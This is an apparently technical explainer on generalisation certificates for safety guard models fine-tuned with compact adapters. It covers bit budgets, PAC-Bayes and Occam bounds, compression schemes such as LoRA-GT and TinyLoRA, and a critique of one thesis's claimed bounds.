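| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10 bits | 39 bits | 155 bits |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 209 bits | 836 bits | 3,345 bits |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 2,168 bits | 8,673 bits | 34,690 bits |

With Egida, an operator who accepts a gap of 20 percentage points is limited to a file about the size of eleven letters of plain text. The number of bits allowed is proportional to the sample size and to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts it to a quarter. At a gap of 5 percentage points, each bit requires 139 labelled examples.

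The binary-kl bound allows more bits when the error rate is well below a half. With an empirical risk of 0.15, it allows about 106 bits for a certificate of 0.35 on Egida, and about 3,600 bits for a certificate of 0.20 on BeaverTails. This improvement doesn't change the order of magnitude.

There is also a simple limit that doesn't depend on a target gap. Suppose the classifier makes no errors at all on the sample. Then $\mathrm{kl}(0\,\|\,p)=-\ln(1-p)$, and if we ignore the small terms, the certificate is

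$$p=1-2^{-|h|/n}.$$

With one bit per example, the bound on the error rate is 0.5, and training errors raise it further. So if the file has more bits than the sample has examples, the certificate is uninformative for any yes-or-no question.

A better formula of the same kind wouldn't remove this limit. There are $2^n$ possible files of $n$ bits and $2^n$ ways to label $n$ examples. If every file encoded a different coin-flipping classifier, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one matched all the labels, and its risk would still be 0.5. A bound that depends only on file length and training error must hold in this case too.

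### Why 300,000 examples don't rescue LoRA

The shortest LoRA file is for a rank-1 adapter, the lowest rank possible, on the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The adapter has about 700,000 trained numbers. Lamb and colleagues rounded each to 2 bits, which gave a file of 1.41 million bits, and then reduced it to 810,384 bits with the general-purpose compressor Brotli. The BeaverTails budget for a gap of 0.05 is 2,168 bits, so the file is about 370 times too long. Cruder rounding can't make up the difference, because the budget allows only one bit per 325 trained numbers.

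The KL divergence is about 562,000 nats. The Hoeffding form then gives a gap of 0.97 on BeaverTails, and adding the training error takes the certificate above 1. The binary-kl bound gives a certificate of 0.93 if we set the empirical risk to 0.146, the test error that Lamb and colleagues report for a rank-4 adapter on the same model. With no training errors, the certificate would still be 0.85.

Lamb and colleagues call standard LoRA vacuous in every case and list 1.000 for it in their tables. Their BeaverTails entries are for rank-2 and rank-4 adapters at 4 bits, which were chosen for their low test error and have longer files than the rank-1 adapter. The rank-1 certificate is not quite vacuous by the usual definition, but its 93 per cent ceiling on the error rate is too high to be useful.

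Collecting more data helps slowly because the gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. BeaverTails has 380 times as many examples as Egida, which reduces the gap from 18.8 to 0.97. To reduce it to 0.05 with the same file, an operator would need about 112 million labelled examples, nearly 60 times as many as PolyGuard's training set contains.

A vacuous certificate does not mean that the adapter is bad. On BeaverTails, LoRA had the lowest test error of any adapter type for all five guard models. But a file of 810,384 bits has room to store all 300,567 labels more than twice over, so its length gives no evidence that the adapter learned a rule instead of memorising the answers.

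### Gaussian distributions over the weights

Counting bits might seem wasteful, since most of the digits in a neural network's weights don't matter. The usual alternative in PAC-Bayes work is to avoid files and use Gaussian distributions. The prior is centred on the starting weights $w_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma_P$, and the posterior is centred on the trained weights $w$ with standard deviation $\sigma_Q$. For $m$ trained weights,

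$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac12\left[\frac{\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2}{\sigma_P^2}+m\left(\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_P^2}-1-\ln\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_P^2}\right)\right].$$

The first term of the divergence grows with the square of the distance that training moved the weights. The second grows with the number of weights, $m$, unless the two distributions are equally wide, in which case it is zero and the divergence is $\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This expression doesn't contain $m$, but it still depends on the number of weights because the squared distance is a sum over all of them.

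This is easier to see with the best possible prior width, $\sigma_P^2=\sigma_Q^2+s^2$, where $s^2=\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2/m$ is the mean squared movement per weight. Substituting it gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac m2\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma_Q^2}\right).$$

If the noise is as large as the typical movement, this is half a bit per weight, or about 350,000 bits for the rank-1 adapter. That is less than half the length of the compressed file, but still more than one bit per example on BeaverTails.

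Larger noise lowers the divergence further. To meet the BeaverTails budget for a gap of 0.05, the noise would have to be about 15 times the typical movement. The certificate would cover the classifier with that noise added, so the noisy classifier would need a low empirical risk. This may be possible, because training moves the weights in a coordinated direction, while random noise partly cancels out.

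The distance from the starting weights can also grow with the sample size $n$. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data, stopping each once it classified 99 per cent of its training examples correctly by a fixed margin. The distance grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. If we keep the width fixed, the KL divergence then grows as $n^{0.8}$ and the McAllester gap shrinks only as $n^{-0.1}$, so ten times as much data reduces the gap by about a fifth. They used a batch size of 1, and the bounds they tested behaved better with larger batches, so these exponents may not hold for guard models.

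### A claimed exception

Guo (2026) claims non-vacuous bounds for rank-16 LoRA on Llama 2 using this Gaussian method in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong. If this were right, ordinary adapters would be certifiable. The loss is the error in predicting the next token, rescaled so that a uniform guess over the vocabulary scores about 1. Predicting tokens is a different task from judging safety, but the same budget applies to any loss between 0 and 1.

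The smallest model has 64 adapted matrices and 8.4 million trained parameters. The thesis starts from a bound of McAllester's type, and the proof then sets the prior's variance equal to the trained adapter's mean squared weight. With that choice, the KL formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac m2\left(\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_P^2}-\ln\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_P^2}\right)\ge\frac m2,$$

because $x-\ln x$ is never below 1. For 8.4 million parameters, the divergence is at least 4.2 million nats. The training set, Alpaca, has about 50,000 examples. The last column of the table shows the smallest gap that these numbers allow.

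| Llama 2 model | Trained parameters | Training loss | Reported bound, by document | Reported gap | Smallest gap from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.4 million | 0.847 | 1.148 | 0.301 | 6.5 |
| 13B | 13.1 million | 0.791 | 1.117 | 0.326 | 8.1 |
| 70B | 41.9 million | 0.724 | 1.071 | 0.347 | 14.5 |

The document-level bounds are all above 1, so they are vacuous even as reported. They are also far too low to follow from the proof. The theorem implies that five times as many parameters should roughly double the gap, but it rises by only 15 per cent between the smallest and largest models.

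The non-vacuous figures, from 0.918 for the 7B model to 0.822 for the 70B, come from counting tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so counting them this way needs a separate justification. Even with that justification, the gap of 0.071 for the 7B model would require about 416 million tokens, or 8,300 per example, far more than Alpaca's short instructions and answers contain.

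The thesis also projects onto 50 directions in weight space, but only to estimate how noise affects the training loss. The KL divergence still covers all 8.4 million parameters. A much noisier posterior with a different prior could have a smaller divergence, but the table lists neither the variances nor the divergences, so we can't check this from the results. The thesis also sets the prior's width from the trained adapter, which breaks the requirement that the prior be independent of the sample. A fixed list of widths and a union bound would easily fix this, but they wouldn't make the divergence any smaller.

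The training losses also look odd. If they are on the same scale as the bounds, a loss of 0.847 is about 9.1 nats per token. A uniform guess would give 10.8, and a working language model should have a loss far below 9.1.

Guo then recommends the bound as a deployment check. In a worked example with 2,000 regulatory documents, Guo evaluates $\sqrt{r(d+k)/N}$ as roughly 0.18 and treats the adapter as certified. But with the stated values of $r=16$, $d+k=8{,}192$ and $N=2{,}000$, the square root is 8.1, and including the 64 matrices counted in the theorem raises it to 65. We can't rely on unstated constants to remove a factor of this size, so operators shouldn't treat the thesis's figures as certificates.

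### Earlier attempts

The oldest approach, uniform convergence, goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971. It bounds the gap between empirical and true risk for every classifier in a class at once, using the VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings the class can produce. For ReLU networks of depth $d$ and width $w$ trained on $n$ examples, Nagarajan and Kolter give a bound of order $dw/\sqrt n$. For their five-layer, 1,024-wide network and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this is about 21 if we set the unknown constant to 1. Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors showed in 2017 that practical networks can fit random labels perfectly, so a bound that covers everything a network could learn cannot be informative.

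Researchers then replaced the parameter count with norms of the trained weights, hoping that gradient descent would find solutions with small norms. In the MNIST experiments of Nagarajan and Kolter, test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, while two leading norm-based bounds, which were already large, rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds in 2017 for small networks with more parameters than training examples. They used Gaussian posteriors and optimised the bound, so their certificates apply to a randomised network that the optimisation has modified. They did not establish whether the method would work for a language model fine-tuned on a small sample.

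Liu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-tuning*, tried training BERT and GPT-2 on a PAC-Bayes bound with only 100 labelled examples per task. For a generalisation gap of 0.2, 100 examples allow a KL divergence of about 12 bits. The first stage of training minimises the bound, with the prior centred on the initial weights and a separate noise level learned for each parameter. On a two-class sentiment task, the training loss stalled at around 1.5 because the KL penalty kept the model from fitting the data. A classifier that always gave each class a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, so a bound that includes a training loss of 1.5 is uninformative.

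The second stage drops the penalty and continues training with the learned noise, and the training loss then falls almost to zero. The resulting BERT classifiers had an average score of 0.573 over five tasks, against 0.533 for ordinary fine-tuning. *PAC-tuning* is evidence that training with a PAC-Bayes penalty can find useful noise levels, but Liu and colleagues evaluate the classifiers by test scores and do not certify them.

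A more promising lead came from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They froze the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short vector $v$ of $d$ numbers, which a fixed random projection $P$ spreads over the whole model:

$$\theta=\theta_0+P(v).$$

"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" defines a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest $d$ for which fine-tuning in a random $d$-dimensional subspace keeps 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, it was 207 on a paraphrase task with about 3,700 examples and 774 on a question-matching task with about 363,000. Larger models and models with more pretraining tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. If that pattern holds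 for guard models, a larger backbone won't necessarily lead to a worse certificate.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also state a generalisation bound whose gap is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, without constants. If we store each number in 16 bits and use the Hoeffding form, the estimated gap is 0.56 on the paraphrase task and 0.11 on question matching, so question matching, which has the larger dataset, would already support a reasonable certificate. A gap of 0.2 on the paraphrase task would require storing each of the 207 numbers in about 2 bits.

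A model that keeps 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's performance can still make many more errors. If full fine-tuning is 90 per cent accurate, the threshold is 81 per cent, and the error rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent. The bound also covers only models trained inside the small subspace. An adapter trained in the ordinary way has the same file size even if a shorter solution exists, so the operator has to train a compact adapter from the start.

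### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

The bit budget limits one family of bounds. Several theorems state broader limits on generalisation bounds, and people sometimes read them as ruling out any useful certificate for neural networks.

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed problems where gradient descent finds a classifier with a tiny test error $\epsilon$, but uniform convergence bounds the generalisation gap by no less than $1-\epsilon$, even when it covers only the classifiers that gradient descent would choose. Their examples are a linear classifier and two kinds of very wide network, all with far more parameters than data points. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous on these problems.

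In the linear example, each input has a short part that determines the label and a long part that is pure noise. Gradient descent learns the useful part, but the weights on the noise also keep a trace of every training example. This trace hardly matters on fresh inputs. But reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a sample that was just as likely as the original, and the classifier gets all of it wrong. A bound that must hold for all the classifiers on a typical sample therefore has to allow for a very large gap between error on the sample and error on fresh inputs.

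The trace takes up too much information to fit in a short file. An adapter of a few thousand bits can't store separate details about 300,000 examples. The theorem also concerns gradient descent without explicit regularisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence might still work with weight decay, which Lamb and colleagues used for LoRA. The Occam bound is the clearest evidence that the result doesn't extend to short files, because it is a uniform bound over all files and still gives low certificates when the file is short enough. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for a whole class of problems to be learnable and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

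Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved a limit specific to PAC-Bayes in 2020. They considered the easy task of learning a threshold on a line, with everything below it in one class and everything above it in the other. A handful of examples is enough to learn this, yet for any algorithm that does so, there is a distribution on which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large. The proof needs an unlimited supply of possible thresholds, so that no prior can give reasonable weight to all of them. Rounding removes this condition. With 65,536 allowed thresholds and equal prior weights, the KL divergence can't exceed 11.1 nats. A rounded adapter also has a finite number of possible values, so the theorem doesn't rule out certifying it, though that number can still be far too large for a useful certificate.

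Michael Gastpar and co-authors proved in 2023 that no bound can be tight for all algorithms and all distributions if it depends only on the sample and the learned classifier, and if the model is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. A guard model fine-tuned with LoRA is that flexible. On Egida, Lamb and colleagues report LoRA adapters with test errors of around 10 per cent and certificates of 1.000. The theorem implies that this kind of looseness must occur for some combination of algorithm and distribution.

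But an operator needs a bound that is valid for every possible classifier and tight only for the one going into service. A guard model whose adapter fits in 80 bits can't match arbitrary labels on 792 examples, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

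## How is a fine-tuned adapter compressed enough to be certified?

An operator can get an adapter's code below a hundred bits by training only a few dozen parameters, rounding each one to 2 bits and storing a single scale for all of them. The certificate is valid only if the prior weights sum to at most 1 and the code contains everything about the classifier that depends on the sample.

### A prior built from code lengths

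The prior weight of $2^{-|h|}$ used earlier is valid only because each file also records its own length. Otherwise, the weights would add up to far more than 1. There are $2^L$ files of $L$ bits, so the files of each length have a total weight of 1, and the files of 1 to 100 bits have a total weight of 100.

A prefix-free code fixes this. In such a code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder reading a stream of bits always knows where a codeword ends. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes down 0s and 1s until they spell a codeword. A codeword of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and two codewords can't both come up first, because neither begins with the other. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1:

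$$\sum_h 2^{-\ell(h)}\le 1.$$

This is Kraft's inequality, and it makes $2^{-\ell(h)}$ a legitimate prior weight.

Lamb and colleagues use a more abstract version called the Solomonoff prior,

$$P(h)=\frac{2^{-K(h|M)}}{Z},\qquad Z\le1.$$

Here $M$ is a fixed decoder, and $K(h|M)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest prefix-free program from which $M$ produces $h$. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, but the certificate doesn't need its exact value. Any valid code for $h$ is at least as long as the shortest one, so

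$$\ln\frac1{P(h)}=K(h|M)\ln2+\ln Z\le K(h|M)\ln 2\le \ell(h)\ln 2.$$

A PAC-Bayes certificate rises with the KL divergence, so overestimating the divergence gives a higher certificate that is still valid. An operator could also get the same value without Kolmogorov complexity by using $2^{-\ell(h)}$ directly as the prior.

Ordinary files aren't prefix-free, but they become so if each one starts with a statement of its own length. The Elias δ code does this cheaply. Take a file of 81 bits. In binary, 81 is 1010001, which has seven digits. The code first announces the seven, which is 111 in binary, with two zeros in front to tell the decoder that three digits are coming. It then gives the digits of 81 without the first, which is always 1. The result is 00111 followed by 010001, or 11 bits in all. For a file of $|h|$ bits, the length statement takes

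$$\lfloor\log_2|h|\rfloor+2\big\lfloor\log_2(\lfloor\log_2|h|\rfloor+1)\big\rfloor+1\ \text{bits}.$$

Lamb and colleagues replaced the simpler Elias γ code, which needs 13 bits to encode the number 81, with Elias δ. To encode the length of a two-million-bit LoRA file, Elias γ needs 41 bits and Elias δ needs 29, but saving 12 bits makes no difference at that size.

### From image classifiers to language models

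The method comes from work on image recognition. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and co-authors obtained non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet classifiers by compressing the networks and counting the bits. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and co-authors made networks compressible from the start by using the random projection from the intrinsic-dimension experiments and training only a short vector $w$. They also trained the values to which the weights could be rounded, then applied arithmetic coding, which gives common values shorter codes than rare ones.

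Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, carried this over to language models with a method called SubLoRA. It applies the random projection to the entries of the LoRA matrices:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

They used it to train GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, from random starting weights $\theta_0$ on a large collection of web pages. The loss for predicting text has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct next token a probability near zero. They capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing over the vocabulary.

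The certificates were barely non-vacuous. The best one bounded the next-token error rate at 96.41 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent for random guessing. LoRA without the random projection gave a bound of 100 per cent. The SubLoRA model also performed poorly. Its validation loss was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for ordinary training, and it often generated ungrammatical text.

In an appendix to the same paper, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with SubLoRA on two yes-or-no tasks, which are closer to the guard-model problem. They got error certificates of 35.27 per cent on QQP (spotting duplicate questions) and 38.89 per cent on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). When they started from random weights instead, the certificates were 71.72 per cent on QQP and 53.42 per cent on CoLA. Pretraining therefore lowered the certificates substantially, as one would expect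 if the backbone already holds most of what the task needs.

A coin flip is too easy a standard to compare these figures with. About 63 per cent of QQP pairs are not duplicates, so always guessing "not duplicate" is wrong about 37 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of CoLA sentences are acceptable, so always guessing "acceptable" is wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The QQP certificate is barely informative by this standard, and the CoLA certificate of 38.89 per cent is uninformative because it is higher than the error rate of constant guessing. CoLA has about 8,500 training sentences, so even with no training errors, that certificate requires the adapter's compressed code to be shorter than about 3,700 bits. The adapter had 30,000 trained numbers, so nearly all of them must have been rounded to the same value.

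Another way to allow a longer code is to count more data points. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) treats each token, rather than each document, as a data point. It replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each token to depend on the earlier ones. The resulting guarantee is narrower because it covers only newly drawn next tokens in contexts that occurred in the training text.

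With 1.2 trillion tokens, Lotfi and colleagues could encode the whole model and still get a useful bound. They used gzip to compress published versions of LLaMA2 with about 2 bits per weight. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits per token, well within the limit of one bit per example. The certificate for next-token error was 58.26 per cent for this model and 47.50 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. By the Hoeffding formula, the penalty for code length is about 20 percentage points for the larger model and 6 for the smaller. A bigger model has a larger penalty here because the code includes all of its weights, whereas an adapter's code leaves out the backbone.

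Guard models can't use this approach because each conversation gets one verdict and has one label, however many tokens it contains. The small bit budgets worked out earlier therefore still apply.

### Training fewer numbers

LoRA files exceed these budgets because the trained matrices grow with the width of the backbone. Even at rank 1, adapting a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns requires $d+k$ trained numbers.

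LoRA-XS removes this dependence. It starts from the singular value decomposition of the frozen matrix $W_0$, which breaks the matrix down into separate directions ordered by strength. LoRA-XS keeps the $r$ strongest directions, freezes them and trains only a small $r\times r$ matrix $R$ that recombines them:

$$W=W_0+U\Sigma RV^\top.$$

LoRA-XS trains $r^2$ values per matrix, regardless of the matrix's width. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that on Qwen2.5-7B, rank-1 LoRA trains about 2.5 million values and rank-1 LoRA-XS trains 196, one for each adapted matrix.

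Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with TinyLoRA. They replaced $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$ and trained only the $u$ weights:

$$W=W_0+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Weight tying means that several matrices share the same vector $v$. With full tying and $u=1$, the adapter for an entire model is a single number. Lamb and colleagues instead give each layer of the guard model its own vector, shared by the seven matrices they adapt in that layer. Each matrix keeps its own random $P_i$.

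The paper's own contribution, LoRA-GT, changes how the tied adapter is stored. Rounding turns each trained number into a small whole number, which the decoder multiplies by a 16-bit scale to recover roughly the original value. Most methods store one scale per tensor or per layer. This adds little to a file of a million bits but takes up most of a very small one, so LoRA-GT uses one scale for the whole adapter.

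The table shows the effect at 2 bits per trained number on Llama Guard 3 1B, which has 16 layers. The last column gives the sizes Lamb and colleagues measured after Brotli compression, and the other columns follow from the storage rules.

| Adapter | Trained numbers | Bits for numbers | Bits for scales | Total | After Brotli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, $r=1$ | 704,512 | 1,409,024 | 3,584 | 1,412,608 | 810,384 |
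| LoRA-XS, $r=4$ | 1,792 | 3,584 | 1,792 | 5,376 | 4,480 |
| LoRA-XS, $r=2$ | 448 | 896 | 1,792 | 2,688 | 2,568 |
| TinyLoRA, untied, $u=1$ | 112 | 224 | 1,792 | 2,016 | 1,672 |
| TinyLoRA, tied by layer, $u=1$ | 16 | 32 | 256 | 288 | – |
| LoRA-GT, $u=1$ | 16 | 32 | 16 | 48 | – |

From LoRA-XS at rank 2 onwards, the scales take up more space than the trained numbers, until LoRA-GT shares the scales. So cutting the trained numbers from 448 to 112 shortens the uncompressed code by only a quarter.

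Adapters this small may not be able to learn from labelled examples. Morris and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school maths problems. With reinforcement learning, training 13 parameters raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95. Supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers of parameters reached 83 and 84 per cent. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs more capacity than learning from a reward because it makes the model reproduce every token of a worked solution, including details that don't matter.

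Guard models also use supervised fine-tuning, but they learn to produce only a verdict of a word or so, which carries at most about one bit of information per example. If the explanation is right, the handicap should be much smaller for them. The results on BeaverTails fit this. Lamb and colleagues found that LoRA-GT's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's, and most of that difference was there before any rounding.

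### One adapter, from training to code

Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers, so a LoRA-GT adapter with one trained number per layer has 32 trained numbers. The first step is ordinary fine-tuning, which does not involve the certificate. The operator computes the singular value decompositions, generates the random matrices from a seed, freezes both, and trains the 32 numbers to predict the correct verdict. Lamb and colleagues ran six passes over their two smaller datasets and two over the larger ones.

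The second step is rounding. At bit-width $b$, the symmetric scheme allows whole numbers from $-q_{\max}$ to $q_{\max}$, where $q_{\max}=2^{b-1}-1$. With 2 bits per number, the allowed values are $-1$, $0$ and $1$, so the decoder can only produce $-s$, $0$ and $s$ for some scale $s$. Rounding to the nearest value is enough. For LoRA and LoRA-XS, Lamb and colleagues used GPTQ, a more elaborate method that chooses the rounded values to preserve each layer's output.

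The scale matters a lot at 2 bits. The cautious choice is the smallest scale that doesn't cut off the largest number:

$$s^*=\frac{\max_i|v_i|}{q_{\max}+\frac12}.$$

At 2 bits, $s^*$ is two thirds of the largest number, and everything smaller than a third of the largest rounds to zero. Suppose one of the 32 numbers is 0.9 and the other 31 are 0.25. Then $s^*=0.6$, the 31 small numbers all become zero, and the sum of squared errors is 2.03. With a scale of 0.27, all 32 numbers become 0.27. This is badly wrong for the large number, but the sum of squared errors falls to 0.41.

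At 4 bits and below, Lamb and colleagues therefore search through the scales smaller than $s^*$ and keep the one with the smallest total error. Over 60 adapters, the search reduced the average relative error at 2 bits from 0.409 to 0.365, which still leaves the 2-bit adapter a crude copy of the trained one. At 8 bits, the error is below 0.5% and the search makes almost no difference.

The third step is packing. The 32 numbers take 2 bits each and share one 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. There is one number per layer, so giving each layer its own scale would raise the total to 576 bits, 512 of them for the scales.

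The operator then compresses the packed code with Brotli at its strongest setting. This shortened the rank-1 LoRA file by 43 per cent, but an 80-bit code has hardly any pattern to exploit, and Brotli's formatting can make it longer. The operator keeps the shorter version and adds one bit to record whether it is the Brotli version.

| Part of the code | Bits |
|---|---|
| 32 trained numbers at 2 bits each | 64 |
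| One shared scale | 16 |
| Flag for raw or Brotli | 1 |
| Elias δ statement of the length, 81 | 11 |
| Total | 92 |

The 92-bit code corresponds to a KL divergence of $92 \ln 2 \approx 64$ nats, the value used in the earlier comparison of bounds. With 792 examples and an empirical risk of 0.15, this gave a certificate of 0.336, which can be informative. Giving each layer its own scale instead of sharing one lengthens the code to 593 bits, including the flag and length statement, and raises the certificate at the same empirical risk to an uninformative 0.647.

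The code must also include the random seed and a record of which configuration the operator chose after seeing the results. A seed of 42, for example, would take 10 bits in the Elias δ code. Recording the configuration takes at most 5 bits, because Lamb and colleagues compared at most 22 combinations of adapter type, size and bit-width within a family. Adding both items would bring the total to 107 bits and the certificate in the example to 0.351. On a sample of this size, each extra bit raises the certificate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

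### What the code has to contain

The code must contain everything that depends on the sample and that the decoder needs to rebuild the classifier. Anything the operator fixed before seeing the sample can go into the decoder without adding to the code length. Without this rule, an operator could build a decoder that outputs the finished adapter whenever it reads a single 1, and declare a code length of one bit. The proof would then fail, because the operator would have designed the decoder after seeing the sample, making the prior depend on the sample.

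The backbone and the decompression program add nothing to the code length. Neither do the matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, which the decoder can compute from the backbone, or the random matrices $P_i$, which it can regenerate from the seed. A prompt that the operator wrote in advance also adds nothing, but a prompt chosen because it worked well on the sample has to be included in the code.

Whether the random seed's bits must be counted in the adapter's compressed size depends on how the operator chose the seed. Lamb and colleagues used the same seed in every run and still counted its bits, which is conservative. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also used one fixed seed but treated it as part of the decoder. Both approaches are valid. An operator who tried twenty seeds and kept the one with the lowest training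 error would have to include that choice in the compressed size.

The compressed code doesn't need to describe the training procedure. Lotfi and colleagues used a few bits to record SubLoRA's learning rate, but a decoder that receives the final numbers doesn't need it. For the same reason, GPTQ can use the training texts when it rounds an adapter.

### When a shorter code makes the certificate worse

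Coarser rounding shortens the code but usually adds errors. Let $h$ be a classifier and $\tilde h$ a more coarsely rounded version of it, with KL costs of $\kappa_h$ and $\kappa_{\tilde h}$ nats. Lamb and colleagues call the change in empirical risk the functional distortion:

$$\delta_n=\hat R_S(\tilde h)-\hat R_S(h).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the generalised Catoni bound depends on the classifier only through the sum $\lambda\hat R_S+\kappa$. Coarser rounding adds $\lambda\delta_n$ to this sum and subtracts $\kappa_h-\kappa_{\tilde h}$ from it. Let $\lambda^*$ be the best $\lambda$ for the original classifier. The certificate doesn't rise if

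$$\lambda^*\delta_n\le\kappa_h-\kappa_{\tilde h},$$

and choosing a new $\lambda$ for $\tilde h$ can only lower it further.

For the 32-number adapter, the 4-bit code takes 159 bits in total and the 2-bit code takes 92, so going down to 2 bits saves 46 nats. If the 4-bit version has an empirical risk of 0.15, $\lambda^*$ is about 1,050 for a dataset the size of Egida and about 23,600 for one the size of BeaverTails. The condition then allows empirical risk to rise by 4.4 percentage points at Egida's size, or 35 more errors among 792 examples, but by only 0.2 points at BeaverTails' size.

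The condition is slightly too strict because it ignores the gain from choosing a new $\lambda$. Comparing the two certificates directly puts the break-even for Egida at 5.1 points. The large difference between the datasets remains because $\lambda^*$ grows roughly with the square root of the sample size.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Across the 60 LoRA-GT adapters, rounding to 2 bits raised the empirical risk by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and rounding to 4 bits by 0.4. Lamb and colleagues found that 2 bits gave the lowest average certificates on their two small datasets, Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and 4 bits on Aegis and BeaverTails. For the 32-number adapter, a 6.5-point increase would outweigh the benefit of 2-bit rounding even on Egida, but the average includes adapters with two or four numbers per layer, for which 2-bit rounding saves more.

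The search for a better scale helps here too. At 2 bits, the average increase was 6.5 points with the search and 12.5 with the cautious scale $s^*$. But the search minimises the error in the trained numbers, which doesn't guarantee fewer wrong verdicts. At 2 bits it lowered the certificate for 40 of the 60 adapters and raised it for 19. Since the code includes the scale anyway, an operator could presumably do better by choosing the scale with the lowest empirical risk, but this would require running the guard model over the sample once for each candidate.

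### Training a large teacher and certifying a small student

Small adapters are harder to train well, but the certificate depends only on the final adapter's encoding. An operator can therefore train a large adapter first and use it to train a small one. Zhu and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers, for instance by running code the model wrote.

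The teacher is Qwen3.5-4B with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, trained by reinforcement learning. The student is the same backbone with a TinyLoRA adapter of 16 numbers at each of 249 places, or 3,984 in total. In a method called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. This provides a much richer signal than reinforcement learning, which gives one reward for a whole answer.

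Finally, they rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five shared values and encoded the results with an arithmetic code that adapts to how often each value occurs. In two of the four subject areas, more than 80 per cent of the numbers rounded to the same near-zero value, and the code used less than one bit per number.

A model that samples its output can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, though this problem mostly doesn't arise for guard models. Zhu and colleagues handle it by drawing random noise for every possible token in advance, adding it to the model's scores and choosing the token with the highest total. The answers have the same distribution as under ordinary sampling, but each one is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the adapter, so the usual union bound applies.

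Let $n$ be the number of training prompts, $g$ the number of answers per prompt, $n_0$ the number of prompts used to measure accuracy and $C$ the code length. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the true accuracy is below the measured accuracy by no more than

$$\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt g}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(3/\beta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\beta)}{2n_0}}.$$

They used $g=64$, $n_0=4{,}096$ and $\beta=0.05$. The last column of the table is the value of this formula.

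| Subject | Training prompts | Code length (bits) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These values match the reported range of 6 to 11 points. Measuring accuracy on only 4,096 prompts accounts for 2.2 points of each gap, which could be reduced by spending more computing time to test more prompts. The certified accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the untrained backbone, so the certificates show that training improved accuracy on new problems. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy.

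Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the pipeline to see what each contributed. Training the TinyLoRA adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the certified accuracy by 15 per cent on average. Replacing TinyLoRA with rank-1 LoRA made the certificates vacuous at every level of rounding. With rank-1 LoRA on a smaller backbone of 2 billion parameters, the certified accuracy was below what that backbone achieved without fine-tuning. Shrinking the backbone doesn't help much because the backbone doesn't count towards the compressed size of the adapter.

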